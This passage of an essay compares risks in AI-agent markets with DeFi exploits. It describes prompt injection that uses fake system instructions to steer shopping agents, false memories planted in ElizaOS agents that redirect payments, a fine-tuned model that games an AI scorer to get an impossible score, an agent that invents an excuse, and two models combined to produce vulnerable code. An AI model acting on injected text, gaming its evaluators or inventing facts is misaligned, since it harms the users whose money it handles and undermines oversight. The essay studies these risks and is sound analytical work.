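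Researchers tested ERC-8183, a draft standard for agents' escrow contracts, on a local blockchain, using tasks whose answers a computer could check exactly. When a designated account decided whether to approve the work, the contract paid for all 12 wrong answers and only eight of 16 correct ones. The researchers had scripted the approvals, rejections and silences, so the results show what the contract allows, not how often evaluators fail. When the contract checked the answers itself and the provider could start the check, it paid for all of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

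Most work that people give to language models has no exact answer, so someone has to judge it. Sun, Xiong and colleagues asked AI models to evaluate 120 existing answers to users' requests. Human raters had scored 72 of these below the researchers' cutoff for a helpful answer. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that ran locally, approved 19 of the 72. When the researchers also required a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to agree, the pair still approved 17. Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two and rejected none.

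Extra evaluators add little if they make the same mistakes. When the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ, averaging the votes of n evaluators is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones. The experiment did not measure this correlation separately, and larger models may judge better, but agents built on the same few models are likely to share some blind spots.

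A chain of agents can't use a flash loan, but it also lacks the safety of an atomic transaction. If the evaluator had rejected the report, the escrow contract would have refunded the user's $40, but the data agent would have kept its $5. Visa points out that when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no established way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

### Text as an oracle

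Lending contracts can lose money by relying on a manipulated price. An agent has a similar weakness, but it relies on many more kinds of information, such as product descriptions, reviews, web pages, messages and its own notes. People who will profit from the agent's decision write much of this text. Adding false statements to it costs them almost nothing compared with the capital needed to move a market price.

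The most direct attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as information. A language model receives its user's instructions and a seller's description as one stream of text, and can follow instructions in the description as if they came from the user. A price oracle can give a lending contract a wrong number, but that number cannot make the contract ignore its rules.

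Bansal and colleagues tested false claims and prompt injection in their marketplace. Some businesses invented awards or reviews in their descriptions, and others tried to frighten customers away from competitors. Two kinds of prompt injection used fake system instructions, one to get agents to choose the business and the other to add false emergency warnings about its rivals.

The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The small models also paid more to businesses that made up awards and popularity.

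Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time, so a dishonest business might still have made the sale by replying quickly.

A signed mandate does not correct a false input. In one experiment that Sun, Xiong and colleagues cite, prompt injection changed how a shopping agent built on AP2 ranked products. The resulting purchase can have a genuine signature and stay within the user's spending limit even though an attacker in effect chose the product, because payment protocols protect the terms of a decision only after the agent has made it.

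False text stored in an agent's memory can also cause harm later. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that handle cryptocurrency. These agents store past conversations and consult them later. The researchers planted false records in this memory, and when a user then made an ordinary request, the agent sent money to the wrong account. The user could not see the false records.

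They then built a test with more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attack cases. Instructions that warned the models about attacks did not reliably protect them once the stored record was corrupt. Additional training worked better, at least on single-step tasks. A planted memory resembles a false price that stays in an oracle after the trade that created it, except that the agent may never receive a newer report to replace the memory.

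### Generative extractable value

Sun, Xiong and colleagues propose a measure that covers the ordering of transactions and the manipulation of text together. Generative extractable value (GEV) is the extra amount a party could gain by controlling what happens around a deal, compared with taking part honestly. They define four sets of strategies, each of which includes the one before:

- **Σ₀:** the party plays its role honestly, and its messages contain only relevant facts.
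- **Σ_order:** it can also control the order of transactions.
- **Σ_message:** it can also choose the messages that other parties' models read.
- **Σ_context:** it can also control what else those models retrieve or receive as background.

If V(σ) is the value the party can expect to capture with strategy σ, before paying for any of this control, then

GEV = sup { V(σ) : σ ∈ Σ_context } − sup { V(σ) : σ ∈ Σ₀ }

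where "sup" means the highest value the party can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The step from Σ₀ to Σ_order corresponds to MEV. The later steps add what the party can gain by influencing how others decide.

Messages alone can create GEV. For example, three agents bid in an auction for an item that is worth 100, 90 and 80 to their users. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding gives a price of 90. If the seller adds flattering language but no new facts to the description, and each agent then bids 5 more than the item is worth to its user, the same agent wins but pays 95. The seller gains 5 without reordering anything, so GEV is at least 5.

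The winner in this example still pays less than the item is worth to its user. If the second user had valued the item at 98, the price would have been 103, and the winner's user would have lost 3. Messages aimed at individual bidders can also send the item to the wrong person. If one message lowers a bid from 100 to 95 and another raises a bid from 91 to 96, the item goes to someone who values it 9 less. Sun, Xiong and colleagues prove that this loss in value is at most twice the largest change in a bid, which is 10 here.

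These results assume that persuasion can shift bids by up to a known amount. The survey does not measure GEV, and apparently nobody has yet measured it in a real market. GEV would be harder to measure than MEV, because researchers can search the possible orders of a few transactions but not every message that might sway a model. The honest baseline is also strict, since it treats any sales talk beyond the facts as a source of extraction. The definition adds the powers in a fixed sequence, so it has no separate category for a seller who can write persuasive messages but cannot influence the order of transactions, which is probably the most common case.

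The marketplace experiments measure only how often particular messages worked on particular models, but they suggest that the message part of GEV depends heavily on which model a buyer uses.

### Weaker agents and worse deals

An agent can also lose money to a better negotiator that tells no lies. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on an internal message board without consulting them again.

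Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one run. In that run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants did not know which model they had.

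| | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so the price differences amount to 12 or 13 percent. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions mattered much less than the model. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

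The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the models apart, since a real preference for Opus could easily produce the same split. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if people believe that better models are worth their price, but the random assignment makes the price differences fairly convincing.

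The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and none of them tried to cheat. In an open market, a business could look for customers with weak agents and offer them higher prices. Every deal would be voluntary in the sense that both agents accepted it within their instructions. A sandwiched trader can calculate her loss from the blockchain, but a customer with a weak agent would need to know what a better agent would have achieved to calculate theirs.

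The agents in the experiment also made mistakes that no opponent had caused. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That invention was harmless, but an agent that made up details about a used bicycle would create a false listing even if its owner were honest.

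### Where the analogy with DeFi fails

A blockchain payment is final, but many purchases by agents will go through cards. A customer can dispute a card payment, and the bank may return the money. This makes many attacks less profitable, because the attacker may not get to keep the money. It also lets dishonest buyers use a service and then dispute the charge.

Card rules do not yet fit agents well. Visa says that the deadlines and evidence rules for disputes assume that purchases happen at human speed, usually with one clear order to examine. If a malicious message redirects an agent's spending, it isn't clear whether the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should pay. Visa has no reason to exaggerate these gaps in its own system, though it does have a commercial interest in presenting card networks as the safer choice.

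Many agents also have identifiable owners. A mandate carries the user's signature, and a merchant that accepts cards has given its name to a bank. A company that manipulates customers' agents can therefore be taken to court, or lose its reputation or its access to payments. This is much less true of x402, where a buyer or seller may be known only by a blockchain account.

Natural language may also make legal action easier. The prosecutions of Avraham Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers ran into trouble because the judges found no false statement that mattered. A restaurant that invents an award to attract customers' agents has made a false statement, and there may be a record of a model relying on it. A hidden instruction such as "always choose this restaurant" is a less familiar case because it is a command rather than a claim, so prosecutors might have to treat it as interference with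 a computer instead of a lie.

The main difference is that a smart contract always applies its code, while a language model may refuse a request or be persuaded to grant it. A lending contract given a false price will lend against it every time. An agent might notice that a bond token can't be worth a hundred times its usual price and decline to lend, even without a rule for that situation. Incomplete contracts need this kind of judgment, which smart contracts lack.

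Yet the same flexibility lets an attacker argue with an agent, and reword the request after a refusal. A developer can work out how a contract will respond to a given input by reading it, but nobody can do that reliably for a language model. Users therefore have to trust tests on examples, and an attacker needs only one message that works and that the tests missed. That message will probably also work on many other agents that use the same model. Unlike the developers of an unchangeable contract, the model's developer can retrain it for everyone at once, but retraining may also change how it responds to other messages.

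## Safeguards for protocols shared by AI agents and people

Nobody can test an agent against every misleading message, so designers also need safeguards that limit the damage when an agent makes a bad decision. DeFi developers have tried versions of most of the measures researchers now propose for agents. Many of these measures have side effects that an attacker or insider can exploit.

### Caps, minimum outcomes and expiry dates

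A spending cap is the simplest safeguard. If the wallet enforces a cap of $50, the agent can't spend more than that, even if someone deceives it. But capping each user's loss doesn't cap the attacker's total gain. A message that works on 100,000 agents built on the same model could take $50 from each, or $5 million in total, and few victims would put much effort into recovering $50. Sandwich bots on Solana similarly make their money from many small gains.

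A minimum outcome has the same weakness as a slippage limit: anyone who can read it knows how little the user will accept. A seller who sees a mandate for two tickets at up to $200 has a reason to charge $200. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could then show that it can afford an offer without disclosing its budget. A seller could still find the limit by starting at $300 and lowering the price until the agent accepts.

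Expiry dates prevent people from using an old authorization in new circumstances, but they also create a deadline that one side can exploit. Under ERC-8183, the draft standard for agents' escrow contracts, the client may choose the evaluator, who doesn't have to put up a deposit. The client gets a refund if the deadline passes without a decision. Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out that a provider who has done the work properly depends on the evaluator to respond. A dishonest client could choose a friend who lets the deadline pass, then keep both the work and the money. If the contract paid the provider when the deadline passed, a provider who delivered worthless work could be paid because the evaluator didn't respond.

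### When everyone obeys the mandate

In the earlier supplier report example, the user paid for year-old prices even though every agent stayed within its mandate. Her spending cap kept the loss small, but an expiry date would have made no difference because the agents finished on time. Her signature proves that she authorized the purchase, which might weaken her position in a dispute.

She could have signed a stricter mandate that rejected any price more than seven days old, but that would have helped only if the payment depended on it. Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran 840 simulated tasks to find out where such assurances get lost, and tried four repairs, including one that made the payment contract check the evidence about the work. Where the work had a checkable answer and the payment took place on another blockchain, this repair prevented nine payments that had no link to accepted work. But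 even with the repairs, the designs secured only 16 of the 68 assurances that the tasks required. Another 12 failed, and the researchers could not confirm the other 40.

Some gaps are easier to close. In a test of the standard x402 software, a payment signed for one resource could buy a different one at the same price. Requiring the payer to sign the request itself fixed this.

In the supplier example, the contract would also need the age of the prices. If it reads a date supplied by the data agent, that agent can write a false one. The user would then at least have a false statement to complain about, which she lacked under the original mandate. If an independent service checks the dates, she is relying on an oracle. Either would be an improvement, but she would have had to foresee the problem, and her next purchase may go wrong in another way.

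### Delays, rate limits and circuit breakers

A delay gives people time to respond, provided that they notice the danger. Beanstalk's depositors had a day's notice and didn't. A rate limit is more dependable because it reduces the loss even if nobody is watching at first. If a pool holds V, allows total withdrawals of r per hour and takes t hours to stop an attack, the attacker can take at most

min(V, r · t)

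Suppose a pool holds $100 million and allows withdrawals of up to $2 million per hour. If an emergency team needs 90 minutes to stop an attack, the pool would lose at most $3 million. The limit has to apply to the whole pool, because an attacker can open any number of accounts. In a panic, the limit would also delay honest depositors, since emptying the pool would take 50 hours. Those with the fastest agents would get out first, and an attacker with a large deposit could use up each hour's allowance to stop the others from withdrawing.

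A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it, and that a temporary halt in trading interrupted the feedback between the programs. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for agents in safety-critical areas, or make agents return to an earlier strategy when the system behaves abnormally. Regulators could also limit the number of agents that interact and control when developers update their models.

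A pause is harder to design well in DeFi. If a lending contract stops liquidations, the collateral can still lose value on other markets, so lenders' losses may grow. If it also blocks repayments, borrowers can't rescue their positions. A borrower facing liquidation might manipulate a price to trigger the pause. Stopping new loans while still accepting repayments avoids most of these problems.

### Human review at machine speed

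People can't check thousands of transactions per second, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI monitors watch every transaction, enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. Automated judges could then place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the novel, complex or high-stakes cases.

A hold works only if it is placed before the money is out of reach. Alqithami warns that a compromised agent could empty a wallet before any human could intervene. Payments that can't be reversed would therefore have to wait for the first check. A seller could also abuse holds by sending a rival payments that look like fraud to try to get the rival frozen.

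Agents may be able to manipulate the AI monitors themselves. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model from 2023, on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models. They then asked it to write movie reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When told that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases, and the scorer returned 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that humans would score the reviews. The training documents had described how to cheat, but nobody had instructed the model to do so. One line of ordinary code could have rejected any score above 10, so it makes sense to use ordinary programs to enforce exact rules and AI monitors for the rest.

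People who can override an automated system may not do so. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a way to avoid the race. With a system called the Credible Layer, a protocol's developers list outcomes that must never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation within one transaction. The network's sequencer, which orders its transactions, simulates each one and drops any that would produce a forbidden outcome. Linea, a layer-2 network, adopted the system in January 2026. This is a good defense against exploits that fit in one transaction, because it acts before anyone loses money. But it can't catch an outcome nobody thought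 to forbid, and a badly written rule could block honest users. Everyone also has to trust the sequencer to apply the rules.

### Who may intervene

Most emergency powers work after an attack has begun. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency measures could in principle have helped in 601 of them. They then studied 52 interventions with reliable records:

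| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Token holders or the wider community | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success rate in the last row is misleading because it rests on five cases, and in some of them validators had already frozen the money before the community voted on what to do with it. The differences in speed are more believable. Even a 30-minute response is far too slow to stop a single transaction, so these powers help mainly when an attacker needs several transactions or hasn't yet moved the money out of reach.

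During Balancer's 2025 exploit, nobody could stop the attack on its older pools because the developers' power to pause them had expired. The developers had limited that power to a set period so that each pool would eventually be beyond anyone's control. In newer pools, where the period had not ended, the team paused trading after an automated alert. But people who hold emergency keys become targets. In October 2024, an attacker compromised the hardware wallets of key holders at the lending protocol Radiant Capital and took about $50 million.

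Elem and Talmon describe the tradeoff with a formula for the expected cost of an emergency system m:

Cost(m) = K(m) + Σ P(h) · [T(m) · D(h) + B(m)]

K is the harm from having the power at all, mainly lost trust. P(h) is the probability of incident type h, and D(h) is how fast it causes losses. T is the time the system takes to contain the incident, and B is the disruption to everyone else. The sum covers all types of incident.

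Suppose a protocol has a 10 percent chance each year of an exploit that takes $1 million per minute, and that any intervention causes $2 million of disruption. If key holders take 30 minutes to act, the expected annual loss is 0.1 × (30 + 2), or $3.2 million. If a council takes 75 minutes, it is $7.7 million. The key holders are the better choice only if the additional distrust they cause costs less than $4.5 million a year. Their speed doesn't help if the exploit takes everything in one transaction. Elem and Talmon present these quantities as aids to thinking, since a designer can't measure most of them.

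### Gnosis Chain's fork

Part of the money from the Balancer exploit was on Gnosis Chain, whose validators approved an emergency rule change (a soft fork) in November 2025 that froze about $9.4 million. Returning the money required a hard fork, a change that every computer on the network has to adopt to stay on the same chain. Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced the hard fork on 12 December. According to The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*, he warned that computers that didn't follow the majority "will get penalized". The hard fork took effect on 22 December, seven weeks after the exploit.

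Lefteris Karapetsas, who founded the portfolio tracker Rotki, supported the fork and argued that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". Another forum member wanted a strict framework for such decisions first. The DeFi commentator Ignas, quoted by Coinspeaker, asked, "Do we hard fork for every hack?" He also told followers that the damage to the chain's immutability had been done in November. He seems right, because the freeze had already shown that validators could block an account. Leaving the money frozen would have hurt the victims without making the chain more neutral.

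Schommers replied that the fork did not affect immutability because it left the chain's history unchanged. The record of past transactions did stay the same, but users also value immutability because it protects what they hold now, and the fork took assets from an account without its holder's signature. He also described the fork as the validators' choice. The validators chose it collectively, but any who disagreed with the majority faced a penalty.

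Gnosis Chain is still permissionless in the sense that anyone can open an account and trade without approval or identification, but a majority of validators can later take that freedom away from someone. Whether the chain is still consent-based is harder to say. The fork is easier to defend because it was public and limited to stolen money than because everyone who uses a blockchain accepts the process by which its validators change the rules. Exploiters similarly argue that users accept whatever the code allows, and anyone who rejects that argument when a depositor loses money should be wary of using it to defend the fork.

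Other blockchains have similar powers. Elem and Talmon cite a study of 166 networks that found 16 that can already freeze funds and another 19 that could do so with minor changes. People can also use these powers for purposes other than undoing thefts. Hyperliquid's validators chose a settlement price that spared their own exchange's vault. In January 2026 Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

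After the same Balancer exploit, a seven-member emergency group at StakeWise, a staking service, recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the attacker's account and issuing replacements. It then started a vote to give up that power. Elem and Talmon recommend that emergency councils be required to seek regular reauthorization, and that blockchains publish in advance their criteria for intervening in an incident. Published criteria make favoritism easier to spot, though a thief who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

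A fork also can't help with the most likely losses from agents, which are small. No community will vote on whether to reverse a 26-cent payment, so users would need a cheap way to dispute small payments, like the one card customers already have.

### Identities, deposits and liability

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have lasting digital identities and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements by others about their record or abilities. A marketplace could certify that a seller has completed its past orders. They mention laws that would go further and ban transactions with unregistered agents. Where a rule depends on counting people, a protocol could also require each user to prove that they are a unique human. BrightID checks this through connections between people who know each other, and Worldcoin by scanning irises.

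Such checks would make false-name tricks harder, though people could sell or lend their credentials. The checks would not settle which conduct is wrong. Avraham Eisenberg publicly defended his trades on Mango Markets, so the difficulty in his case was deciding whether they were illegal, not finding him. An agent can also benefit from a reputation for bad behavior. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent could become known for carrying out threats even when doing so harms itself, if it can withstand the harm and escape punishment.

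The privacy objection is serious because a reputation system has to record what agents do, and an agent's purchases reveal a lot about its user. Zero-knowledge proofs could let an agent show that it belongs to a registered person without revealing which one. But a cheated customer could sue only if someone can recover that person's name, and users would have to trust whoever can. Registration would also exclude people who lack documents or refuse an iris scan, and it would favor companies that can afford the paperwork.

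Deposits can deter anonymous participants. A forfeitable deposit S deters cheating when

p · S > G

where p is the chance of losing the deposit and G is what the cheater gets to keep. The penalty in the 2023 MEV-Boost exploit was far too small to pass this test. Small purchases look easier to protect, but cheating can be repeated. A seller with a $1,000 deposit who collects 10,000 payments of $1 before the first complaint comes out $9,000 ahead even after losing the deposit. The deposit would have to grow with the number of unfinished orders, which is hard on small sellers. Whoever decides disputes also gains the power to take deposits. Kleros, a dispute service, selects jurors in proportion to what they stake. Splitting a stake across many accounts therefore gains nothing, but wealthier jurors have more influence.

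Legal liability would give companies a reason to be careful even when a deposit is too small to do so. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the user nor the developer could reasonably have expected an agent's behavior, nobody may be liable. When several parties are responsible, courts can apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of them. This helps victims, but a careful company might then refuse to deal with strangers' agents for fear of paying for their mistakes.

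Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. But a corporation has assets and a registered address, and the agents behind the supplier report met for one task and shared neither. They also arguably weren't coordinated, since each just did its own job.

Enforcement is harder across borders. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent's developer, computers and users may be in different countries, and that international oversight of AI has been slow. Even within the United States, prosecutors brought the Mango manipulation charges in the wrong district. In practice, liability would fall mostly on companies that are easy to find, while someone running a freely available model from abroad might escape it.

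### Testing agents together

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to get models to produce vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them succeeded 43 percent of the time when used together, because the researchers could divide the work between them. Both models are now old, but the result shows that testing models separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined.

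DeFi's reviewers have made a similar mistake. For example, Blend's audit competition left out the oracle and the market that the YieldBlox attacker later used. A test of the whole system would give an adversarial agent access to copies of the lending contract, the oracle and the market, and reward it for any profit. For agent markets, Hammond and colleagues recommend testing with a wide range of partners, including malicious ones. Such testing would require competing companies to share systems they consider commercially sensitive, so governments may have to arrange it.

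Simulations can reveal failures but rarely rule them out. Sun, Xiong and colleagues checked every possible input for one task, in 11,648 runs, but the task was only to sort lists of at most five numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. Attackers can also practice on a realistic simulator.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilot programs under regulators' supervision, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy grid. Pilots would include behavior by real participants that a simulation leaves out. But a pilot with little money in it gives skilled attackers little reason to try, so a year without attacks on campus would be weak evidence of security in a market worth billions.

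### How open agent markets should be

Both policy papers argue that people should design the rules of agent markets before the markets grow large. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. They consider a completely sealed economy useless and suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Attackers in DeFi have concentrated on bridges between blockchains, which suggests that they would concentrate on this currency exchange too.

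Hammond and colleagues put more weight on research, joint testing and restrictions in particular fields, such as limits on the binding commitments that agents can make where the stakes are high. They admit that it is not yet clear what restrictions on multi-agent systems should contain or where they would be feasible.

One argument for keeping agent markets open is that a company that registers agents can exclude its competitors' agents and call them unsafe. Open protocols let a new seller reach customers without asking an established platform, and let users change agents without losing access to the market. Both papers accept part of this argument. Tomašev and colleagues call for open standards to prevent "walled gardens", and Hammond and colleagues want minimum compatibility standards so that users don't get locked in. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a model of traffic control in which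 the best overall result required decentralized competition.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to keep an agent out. The DeFi record suggests that the answer should depend on whose money is at risk. An agent that buys a one-cent weather record with its user's own money can do little harm to strangers, so there is little reason to identify it. An agent that borrows from a shared pool, or trades in a market that sets the price of other people's collateral, can cost many people their savings. Deposits and rate limits are easier to justify in those cases, and they don't require the agent to be identified.

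Composability makes even this restriction hard to enforce, because an agent that doesn't meet the conditions can pay one that does to trade on its behalf. The approved agent could be held liable for what its customers do, but it would then have to decide which customers to trust, much as a bank does.
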